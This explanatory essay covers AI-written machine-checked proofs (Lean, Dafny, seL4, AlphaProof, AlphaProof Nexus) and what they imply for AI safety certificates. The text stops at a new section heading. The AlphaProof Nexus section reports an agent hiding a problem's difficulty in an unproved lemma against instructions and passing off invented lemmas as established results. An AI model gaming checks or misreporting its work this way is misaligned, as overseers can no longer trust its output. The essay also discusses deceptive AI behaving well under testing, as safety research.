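# AI-written formal proofs in mathematics and software, 2024 to 2026, and what they show about AI-written safety certificates

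## What a machine-checked proof is and what a safety certificate would need

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Proof assistants are programs that check these proofs and help people write them. Mathematicians use them to check that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Software engineers use them, or related tools called program verifiers, to prove that code does what its designers intended on every input, including untested ones. The field is decades old, and for most of that time the obstacle was labour, because experts had to write the proofs by hand and a proof could be more than twenty times as long as the program it was about.

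AI systems have taken over much of the work of writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved olympiad problems in the proof assistant Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, dates the change in everyday research to early 2026. That February, a collaborator of Taylor's suggested having language models translate their papers into Lean, and within a month two of their joint papers were done. The change matters to AI safety because of a 2024 proposal that a powerful AI system should come with a mathematical guarantee of its safety, with other AI systems doing much of the work of producing it. Whether the recent successes support that proposal depends on what a machine-checked proof establishes.

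### Statements, proofs and kernels

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its main attraction for mathematicians is Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines that, by Taylor's description, covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate school. A Lean user writes definitions, then a statement, then a proof. Here are a definition and a statement about it, with the proof still missing:

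```
def larger (a b : Int) : Int := if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem larger_spec (a b : Int) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line defines a function that returns the larger of two integers. The theorem is that, for any integers a and b, the result is at least as large as both and (∧) equals one or (∨) the other. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so a user can lay out a long argument and fill the gaps later.

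To replace the placeholder, the user writes tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "finish this by integer arithmetic". The tactics build a proof term, a complete derivation in Lean's core logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. *What is the kernel?* defines it as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of the logic and check them for correctness. The rest of the system can be large, complex and buggy without putting soundness at risk because, as the Lean manual explains, a faulty tactic can only produce a term that the kernel rejects. Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, works the same way. According to Rocq's *Introduction and Contents*, its users have verified a C compiler, CompCert, and the proof of the four colour theorem. Because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof, it matters little whether a person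 or a language model wrote it.

Every proof rests on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly, that equivalent propositions are equal, that one may pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and that related elements become equal once a construction called a quotient merges them. Users can add more, but a false axiom can make other false statements provable. Lean's *Axioms* chapter declares a false statement as an axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in one line. The `sorry` placeholder also adds an axiom, a special one that can prove any statement. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so an added axiom or a `sorry` anywhere in that chain shows up.

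Lean's advice on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For the highest-risk cases, it recommends the tool comparator. Someone first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the proved theorem matches the trusted statement. The tool's Lean package page also describes a list of permitted axioms and an optional run through a second kernel. Users must still trust the logic, the kernel, the tool and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement. A checker can't remove the need to trust that person, because a theorem can have a valid proof and still mean something other than what its readers think it means.

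### When a solver looks for the proof

In Lean and Rocq, someone has to supply the proof, even if tactics do the routine parts. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. In both, the programmer instead writes the code with a contract, which states the preconditions that must hold when a function starts and the postconditions that must hold when it returns. An automatic solver, typically Z3, then searches for a proof that the code meets the contract.

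The first exercise in the beginner's guide to Dafny is, again, the larger of two integers. One solution is:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The function needs no precondition, since any two integers will do. Dafny translates code and contract into an intermediate language, Boogie, which computes the weakest precondition of the code: the condition that has to hold beforehand for the code to finish with the postcondition true. If P is the precondition, s the code and Q the postcondition, then, as *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) sets out, the formula to prove is P ⟹ wp(s, Q). For `Max` it comes to two conditions, one for each branch, with the returned value put in place of c:

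- if a ≥ b, then a ≥ a, and a ≥ b, and (a = a or a = b);
- if a < b, then b ≥ a, and b ≥ b, and (b = a or b = b).

Z3 receives the negation of this formula and looks for integers that make the negation true. It finds that none exist, which proves the original formula.

Both conditions are easy to check by eye, and checking them shows why the result covers every input. The letters stand for arbitrary integers, and any pair of integers satisfies either a ≥ b or a < b. Testing can't cover every input, because two 64-bit integers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸. Even a test suite that runs every line of a program can miss inputs that make it fail. *seL4*, a paper on the operating-system kernel of that name, gives the example of a fragment that computes x/y if x < y, and y/x otherwise. The inputs (4, 2) and (8, 16) run every line and both branches, but neither exposes the division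 by zero at (0, −1) or at (−1, 0).

When Dafny rejects a program, either the code conflicts with the contract or the solver has failed to prove something true, and according to the guide it can be difficult to tell which. Solvers of this kind also usually can't do proofs by induction on their own. Programmers therefore add hints, such as an intermediate assertion, a property that each pass through a loop preserves, or a lemma with its own proof. Verus also has a counterpart to `sorry`, the command `assume`, which makes the solver accept a claim without proof, so after `assume(false)` it accepts even 2 + 2 = 5.

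A contract can also be true but nearly worthless, because a specification, meaning a formal statement of what a program must do or must never do, constrains only what it mentions. Without the second line of the postcondition of `Max`, a function that returns |a| + |b| passes, although it gives 8 for the inputs 3 and 5. If only the first line is missing, a function that always returns a passes. The Dafny guide gives a similar example, an absolute-value function whose only stated property is that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies that property.

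A subtler gap is that `int`, in Dafny and in Verus's specifications, means the mathematical integers, which are unbounded, while a processor's integers have a limited range. `Max` only compares and copies values, so it would still be correct with a processor's integers, but code that does arithmetic often would not be. The Verus guide has a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by eight by doubling it three times. Verus rejects the function until a precondition limits the input to between −16 and 15, because values outside that range overflow. So even a proof about a few lines of code depends on a description of something outside the code, in this case the machine's arithmetic.

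Solver-based tools also require more trust than a small kernel does. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) points out that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that earlier work found soundness bugs in both. A soundness bug in a verifier is serious because it can let a false claim through. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) notes that users also have to trust the compiler's translation into a language like C# or Rust, and that language's own tools. Nezamabadi and colleagues built a verified replacement for a subset of Dafny, with a compilation route down to machine code, inside the proof assistant HOL4, so the missing proofs can be supplied in principle. In practice, engineers have accepted unverified tools in exchange for automation. Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny, and the engine runs a billion times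 per second according to *MINIF2F-DAFNY*.

### What a verified system cost before AI

seL4 is the usual benchmark for how much human work a machine-checked software proof takes. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges on the processor, so any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. Its developers finished the first complete proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The figures below combine the account in *seL4* with *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project.

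| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler |
| Code that the proof covers | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof script | 200,000 lines |
| Design, coding, documentation and testing | about 30 person-months |
| Proof | about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |
| Developers' estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 person-years of proof, 8 in all |

That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C, and eight months of proving for each month of building. Much of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, so 11 person-years is the fairer figure to compare with AI-written proofs, or 6 if one accepts the developers' guess about a second attempt. Re-verifying changes also took a lot of work. One optimization touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and re-verifying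 it took about a person-year.

Of the 160 bugs found in the C code, testing and early use had caught 16, and the proof work found the rest. The proof also led the team to make some 300 changes to the abstract specification, the top-level description of what the kernel should do, and 200 to a more detailed specification beneath it. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design. Even experts don't get a specification right at the start, and in this case trying to prove things about it did much to correct it. It's unclear whether that would still happen if an AI system did the proving and nobody had to struggle with the details.

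The theorem is that the C code always behaves as the abstract specification allows. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The developers stated that this didn't make seL4 "secure for all purposes", since security would need its own definition and covers the whole system, including its users. The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything to the memory they can reach, so the guarantee holds whether they are benign, buggy or malicious. This choice bears on AI because the proof doesn't depend on predicting how those programs behave. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports that the proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines and extend to the compiled binary, and that no verified property has failed since 2009.

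### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposes applying this style of assurance to AI systems. Its argument starts from the weakness of testing. Testers may fail to find a model's dangerous behaviour, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well during it. Any conclusion from tests also assumes that the situations a system meets in use will resemble those in the tests, and capable AI may itself make that assumption false by changing the world.

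The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof. If none is available, the certificate may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the computation runs longer.

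Unlike a proof about `Max`, a safety certificate needs a world model. The contract of `Max` relates outputs to inputs, and both are inside the computer. A requirement such as "never take an action that injures a person" relates outputs to outcomes, so the world model has to connect a command sent to a motor, or a paragraph of medical advice, with what happens next. Under the definition, the model should cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of assuming too much can happen. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the approach seL4's developers used for programs, which is to define a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to show that each one is safe. This avoids the need to predict people, but it quickly becomes restrictive. An operating system can tolerate users who might do anything because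 it controls what they can reach, while a self-driving car whose model lets every pedestrian leap in any direction might never be able to drive.

AI could help produce each part. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which use random steps to define how likely each outcome is, and human experts could audit the result. The paper grades world models by how much assurance they would give, from none at all to models checked against the laws of physics. AI systems could also suggest specifications, criticize them, and generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. They could find the proofs too. As a safeguard, the paper suggests using a system for this that is trained only on mathematics and computer science and can act only through a theorem prover, so that it would learn little about the outside world. Everyday practice has been different, at least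 in mathematics. The Lean proofs that Taylor describes come from general-purpose frontier models that anyone can subscribe to.

People can rely on an AI-written proof without understanding it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that checking a proof takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, and that people need to understand only those lines. This kernel argument is sound for proofs, but it doesn't extend to the other two parts of a safety certificate, the world model and the specification. A kernel can't detect that a world model is false or that a specification leaves out something people care about.

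One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper's first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows the system safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a guarantee of only about 37%, and a guarantee of 99.9% requires an error rate of one in a million. The proof does not supply ε, which has to come from data or judgement. The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That seems right, but people might not be able to read and audit such a model, and the paper acknowledges that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where humans are involved. The last and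 most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. The paper also proposes monitoring the system in use, with a trustworthy backup system to take over when observations contradict the model.

The proposal can be carried out in part, because it includes narrower targets, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI translation of code from C to Rust with a proof that the new program is equivalent to the old one. For the translation, the world model is only a set of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Ordinary verified software is therefore already a small instance of the scheme, with a world model that people know how to write.

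### Four questions to ask of a proof

Two results that both carry the label "verified" can differ enormously in what they tell anyone. Four questions bring out the difference.

1. What was proved? A proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than a proof that it always returns the right answer, and either may cover only part of the code.
2. Who wrote the statement? It may be a person, an AI system, or a person who has read and corrected an AI system's draft. Taylor found that some ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that Lean versions of Taylor's own papers said the right thing. That is encouraging, though an author checking a familiar theorem has an easier task than an engineer checking a new definition of harm.
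3. Which model does it rest on? A theorem about the integers needs no model of anything physical. A proof about software needs a description of the programming language or of the processor's instructions, and a proof about a robot needs one of the robot and its surroundings.
4. What must be trusted? The answer always includes a checker and its axioms, and depending on the case it may take in a solver, a compiler, hardware or unverified code at the edges.

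The third of the four questions is likely to be the hardest for a safety certificate, but it hardly arises in pure mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest.

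## AlphaProof, from the 2024 olympiad to open problems

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that finds proofs in Lean. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. A companion system solved a fourth, and together they were the first AI systems to match a silver medallist's score. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published sixteen months later, describes the whole method.

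AlphaProof is based on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn without human games because the rules determine who has won, and Lean's kernel can similarly check whether a proof is complete. But AlphaProof also needed a huge supply of statements to prove, whereas AlphaZero could start every game of chess from the same position. People had written far too few such statements in Lean.

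### Eighty million statements

The team therefore fine-tuned a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, a task called autoformalization. The first training examples were about 2,500 problems that Lean experts had formalized by hand. To improve the model, the team had it translate problems that experts had already formalized, and AlphaProof tried to prove that each translation was equivalent to the expert's version. Translations that passed became new training examples, and the collection grew to about 70,000. The finished model wrote many versions of each problem, turning roughly one million problems into 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 later used for AlphaProof's main training.

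Before the 2024 olympiad, a panel of Lean experts judged the translator's formal statements of 50 olympiad problems, one attempt per problem, and accepted 60% as correct. The rate was 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics.

Mistranslations hardly matter for training. Suppose a text says that subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives the number back, and the translator writes this as a claim about Lean's natural numbers, (n − 1) + 1 = n. Subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the claim is false for n = 0. A disproof of the claim is still correct reasoning about Lean's natural numbers, and the kernel can check it like any other proof. In training, AlphaProof was assigned to disprove statements as often as to prove them, so it could learn as much from a false statement as from a true one.

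The same disproof would be useless as a certificate, because it doesn't apply to the subtraction intended in the original text. A mistranslation that makes a statement provable is worse. If the translator writes assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the kernel accepts a proof of a theorem that applies to nothing. Training only requires that Lean can parse the statement and that the verdict on it is correct, whereas a certificate also requires that the statement is the intended one. AlphaProof's training gave it no practice at judging that.

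### From a statement to a proof

The core of AlphaProof is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, small by the standards of language models. It takes in the current state of a Lean proof, meaning the facts available and the goals still open, and outputs tactics to try next and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs. Before any reinforcement learning, the network trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then on 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib.

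One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues published shows how short a successful attempt can be. The problem, from the 2020 olympiad, gives real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's first tactic applies a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Since the four numbers add up to 1, they can serve as the weights, and the theorem gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². This removes the variable exponents and leaves (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1 to prove. The second tactic, `nlinarith`, a general tool for such inequalities, proves this with a few facts about cubes as hints.

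Most proofs are longer, and the network's first suggestions often lead nowhere, so AlphaProof searches a tree of possibilities. Each node is a proof state and each branch a tactic. At a state s, the search follows the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

The first term favors tactics that seem to lead quickly to a proof. It equals 0.99 to the power k − 1, where k is the estimated number of tactics left, so a tactic one step from the end scores 1 and one twenty steps away scores 0.83. The second term favors tactics that the search has rarely tried. N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried tactic a in state s, N(s) is the total for all tactics in that state, and c(s) grows slowly with the number of visits. π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives the tactic. With τ set to 200, this probability has almost no effect, since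 even a tactic with a probability of 1% keeps a weight of 0.98. The network guides the search mainly through which tactics it samples, six at a time.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which need proofs. The search then works on the one that looks hardest, which makes sense because if any subgoal is unprovable, work on the others is pointless. In training, each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the two-step proof above scores −2. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, which favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

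During the main training phase, a scheduler assigned AlphaProof statements, each with an instruction to prove or to disprove it. The scheduler prioritized new statements and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search after each failure. Every proof or disproof that Lean accepted became training data for the network, and AlphaProof discarded failed attempts. As the network improved, the search found proofs in fewer steps and could solve harder statements.

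For the hardest problems, the team repeated this process on a single target. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate lemmas, and a program added systematic changes to the assumptions and goals. After up to fifteen rounds there were hundreds of thousands of variants, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original. On two benchmarks, this training raised the share of solved problems by about 15 percentage points compared with twelve TPU-hours of search. Reinforcement learning aimed at one theorem was very unusual. Jason Rute, commenting in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2024) days after the olympiad result, knew of only one earlier paper that had done it.

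During the search, AlphaProof uses its own axioms, for example to set one goal aside while it works on another. Each finished proof therefore goes through the standard Lean program again, with a check that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the organizers released the problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former olympiad gold medallists, marked the solutions under the official rules.

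| Problem | Field | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

The total was 28 points out of 42. Gold began at 29, a score that 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Only five contestants solved problem 6. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. The team used it because Mathlib lacked so much olympiad geometry that many such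 problems couldn't be stated in Lean.

Lean experts translated the other five problems by hand. The judges had agreed to this because they cared about whether the system could solve a formally stated problem, and because contestants also receive the problems in their own language. In a side experiment, the automatic translator got problems 1, 2 and 6 right. The experts had more trouble with problem 5 and failed to formalize it within the first day. In that problem, a snail crosses a board with hidden monsters, learns where they are by running into them, and needs a strategy that is sure to succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Of the contest's problems, it is the closest to a world model with an agent in it. A single example proves little, but it is suggestive that experts took longer to formalize this toy world than any of the other problems.

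Several problems also required finding an answer before proving it. Problem 1 was to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The correct answer is the even integers. Gemini produced 500 candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof tried to refute each within ten minutes. "All integers", for example, fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. Gemini could guess freely because any candidate AlphaProof refuted was certain to be wrong. AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

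### Two benchmarks fill up

Researchers usually compare provers on two sets of Lean statements. miniF2F consists of problems from school competitions, and PutnamBench of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America. Hubert and colleagues added formal-imo, 258 olympiad problems from past years without geometry. For PutnamBench they kept 189 problems out of training and tested on those. Their results, beside two open provers of 2025, were:

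| System | Computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench (held-out part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | – | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | – | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

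Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are language models that mix explanations in ordinary language with Lean code, whereas AlphaProof searches for a proof one tactic at a time. Goedel-Prover-V2, another open prover from that year, was also trained on synthetic problems and learned to correct its failed proofs. The comparison on miniF2F is somewhat unfair to the open provers, because the AlphaProof team first corrected the benchmark. Some of its statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions. The team also found mistranslated problems in PutnamBench. Both benchmarks were public and in regular use, so quite a few readers had missed these errors.

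The 56% on PutnamBench is out of date as a measure of what provers can do. On the Putnam exam of December 2025, whose problems no system could have seen beforehand, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of 12 in Lean, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). A proctor gave AxiomProver's developer the problems as each part of the exam began, and the system had solved eight by the end of the exam, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Its proofs are long, with 652 lines for the first problem, which took 110 minutes, and 1,333 lines for the third, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

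These scores leave a lot unmeasured. A competition problem has a solution that a good student can find in an hour or two, and it uses concepts that Mathlib already defines. The benchmarks also supply the statements, so a system could score 100% on both without having to decide what a theorem should say or whether an unfamiliar definition captures what its author meant.

### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

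At the 2025 olympiad, Google DeepMind's main entry wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the entry, an advanced version of its language model Gemini Deep Think, solved five of the six problems for 35 points, enough for gold. It worked from the official problem texts, with no translation, and finished within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI also scored 35 points.

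Two companies submitted Lean proofs. Harmonic, which makes the prover Aristotle, posted proofs for five of the six problems, and ByteDance solved four with Seed-Prover, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. People still had to put the questions in a form that these systems could use. So the formal and informal systems were about equally strong, but a formal proof needs someone to check the statement, while an informal one needs an expert to read every line.

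A year later, RedNote's language model dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). RedNote said that the organizers graded its solutions and that the rules forbade human intervention during the test. Huawei announced a perfect score for its model Celia in the same week. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. In a less formal trial, an investor gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that all four scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

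This also settles a doubt that many people had about whether systems like AlphaProof could do more than grind out straightforward solutions. Before the 2025 contest, the blogger lemmata raised this doubt in *AlphaProof and the IMO*, noting that the problems AlphaProof had missed seemed to call for deeper understanding and more creativity. AlphaProof was indeed weak in combinatorics, where it solved just 20% of past olympiad problems even with 500 TPU-days per problem, compared with 73% in algebra. But perfect scores at the olympiad include the combinatorics problems, and the best evidence since then comes from questions that no human had answered.

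### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported on AlphaProof Nexus, a framework in which a general language model directs the proof search and can use AlphaProof as a tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the framework on 353 open problems from the catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

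The simplest agent in the framework is a loop around Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user supplies a Lean file with the theorem, the definitions it needs and `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks the parts the agent may change. Gemini edits those parts, Lean compiles the file, and any error message goes back to Gemini. If an episode ends with gaps in the proof, the agent adds a comment with lessons from the attempt, and the next episode starts from there. The full version can also send gaps to AlphaProof, and its agents share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean checks only whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper language model ranks the unfinished ones by how promising they look, using Elo ratings as in chess.

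Problem 125, open since 1996, illustrates the level of difficulty. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and B the numbers with the same property in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The problem asks whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the whole numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive fraction for all large enough N.

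The answer is no, and a small case shows why. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, while any sum that uses a larger member of either set is at least 243, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. A similar gap appears wherever a power of 3 is close enough to a power of 4, and the agent's proof uses these gaps repeatedly to show that the set of sums has lower density zero. In a run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof failed to prove the key lemma in one piece. Gemini then split the lemma into three parts (the existence of such close powers, the gap at each of them, and the conclusion), and AlphaProof proved all three.

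The agent solved nine of the 353 problems, or 2.5%. The nine come from seven numbered entries in the catalogue, and two are variants of the listed problem, one of which Erdős never posed. Still, people had tried and failed to solve several of the nine. Both parts of problem 12 date from 1970, and earlier papers had discussed them. The quoted cost doesn't include the attempts on the 344 problems that the agent didn't solve.

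The team later ran the simple loop on the nine problems that the full version had solved, and it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the rest. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and neither did the simple loop with smaller Gemini models. Because the comparison covered only problems that the full version had already solved, it can't show which others the simple loop might have solved or missed. It does suggest that the specialized training behind the 2024 result has lost much of its importance. The language model now does most of the reasoning, and the feedback from Lean is what remains of the original design.

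Failed attempts show why that feedback mattered. The team found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one lemma, which restated the target in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. It did this even when instructed not to. In other attempts, it left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results, when it had invented them. An expert would have had to notice each of these moves in an informal proof, but Lean rejects them all automatically.

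The agent also worked on questions that mathematicians brought to it. It settled a fifteen-year-old question in algebraic geometry and, in optimization, proved that the error of a known algorithm shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The team had left the algorithm's step sizes open, so the agent searched for them and the proof together and found a schedule with a better guarantee than the known one. This is closer than an Erdős problem to what a safety certificate would need, because the agent designed part of the algorithm along with the proof of its behaviour, though the algorithm was still a purely mathematical object.

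Other work starts with a proof in ordinary language. Gemini Deep Think's research agent, Aletheia, solved the main case of Erdős problem 1051 with an informal proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a set of agents that formalized the paper containing that result in 8,513 lines of Lean. The commercial prover Aristotle had failed to formalize the same paper after tens of hours.

### Where the statements come from

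The statements in the Erdős run came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library in which contributors write open problems in Lean. After each success, experts on the team checked that the statement matched the original question. *LEAP*, another system for formal proofs, took its Erdős problems from the same library. *LEAP* (2026) thanks one person, Moritz Firsching, for all the formal statements of those problems, and names the four people who formalized its olympiad problems.

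The checks were necessary because the original text of problems 125 and 741 used only the word "density". The agent first found proofs for natural density, the limit of a set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows. That limit doesn't always exist, and a claim about natural density can fail for that reason alone. The catalogue now specifies lower density in one problem and upper density in the other, and the agent solved the corrected versions too. The agent also first solved an unintended version of a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two classes of functions coincide. It solved the problem for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved the counterexample correct.

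We should expect errors like these from a strong prover, because it looks for any proof of the statement it is given, and a loophole in the statement is often the easiest way to one. In the file for problem 125, the agent had to fill in an answer and prove that it is equivalent to "the lower density is positive". If it could fill in that same phrase, the theorem would be trivially true and uninformative. AlphaProof Nexus therefore has a validator that checks for unsafe changes to the statement. As provers become more capable, people have to write and guard statements more carefully. More capable provers are also better at finding faulty statements, provided that somebody reads a suspiciously easy proof and asks why it was easy.

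AI systems have begun to write the statements as well. Gemini translated 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. People then reviewed the results and confirmed 44 conjectures as correctly formalized and newly proved. The test on the first terms is effective and easy to run because the encyclopedia lists the correct values. A specification of acceptable behaviour seldom comes with such a list, so it would be harder to check this way. AxiomProver also translates problems into Lean itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), and five journals have accepted papers with its proofs. Mathematicians write the text that accompanies those proofs, so a person still has to understand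 what the theorem says.

Newer benchmarks use open problems, and stating these formally takes judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures. Fifty come from Formal Conjectures, and the benchmark's own autoformalization pipeline produced the other 18. Where Formal Conjectures offered several versions of a problem, one of the benchmark's authors chose the most representative. One problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Because the benchmark accepts only a proof or a disproof, this problem became three conjectures, one for each number.

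*h1* (2026) describes a prover that solved eight targets from Formal Conjectures, two of them only after corrections to their statements. Proofs accepted by Lean don't all depend on the same trusted code. Lean's `native_decide` tactic settles a claim by running compiled code, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. When the *h1* team disallowed it, 35 previously accepted proofs across nine runs no longer counted.

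The record since 2024 is fairly strong evidence that, given a correct statement in a well-developed area, search against a reliable checker can find proofs that people had missed for decades, although it still fails on most open problems. It is much weaker evidence that AI can get the statements right by itself, because in nearly all of the cases above a person wrote the statement, chose it or checked it afterwards. That was manageable because a typical statement takes a few lines and uses definitions already in Mathlib, so an expert can compare it with the original question in one sitting. Formalizing a whole theory, as AI agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, also requires new definitions, and an error in any one of them can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

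## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized in eleven days, 2026

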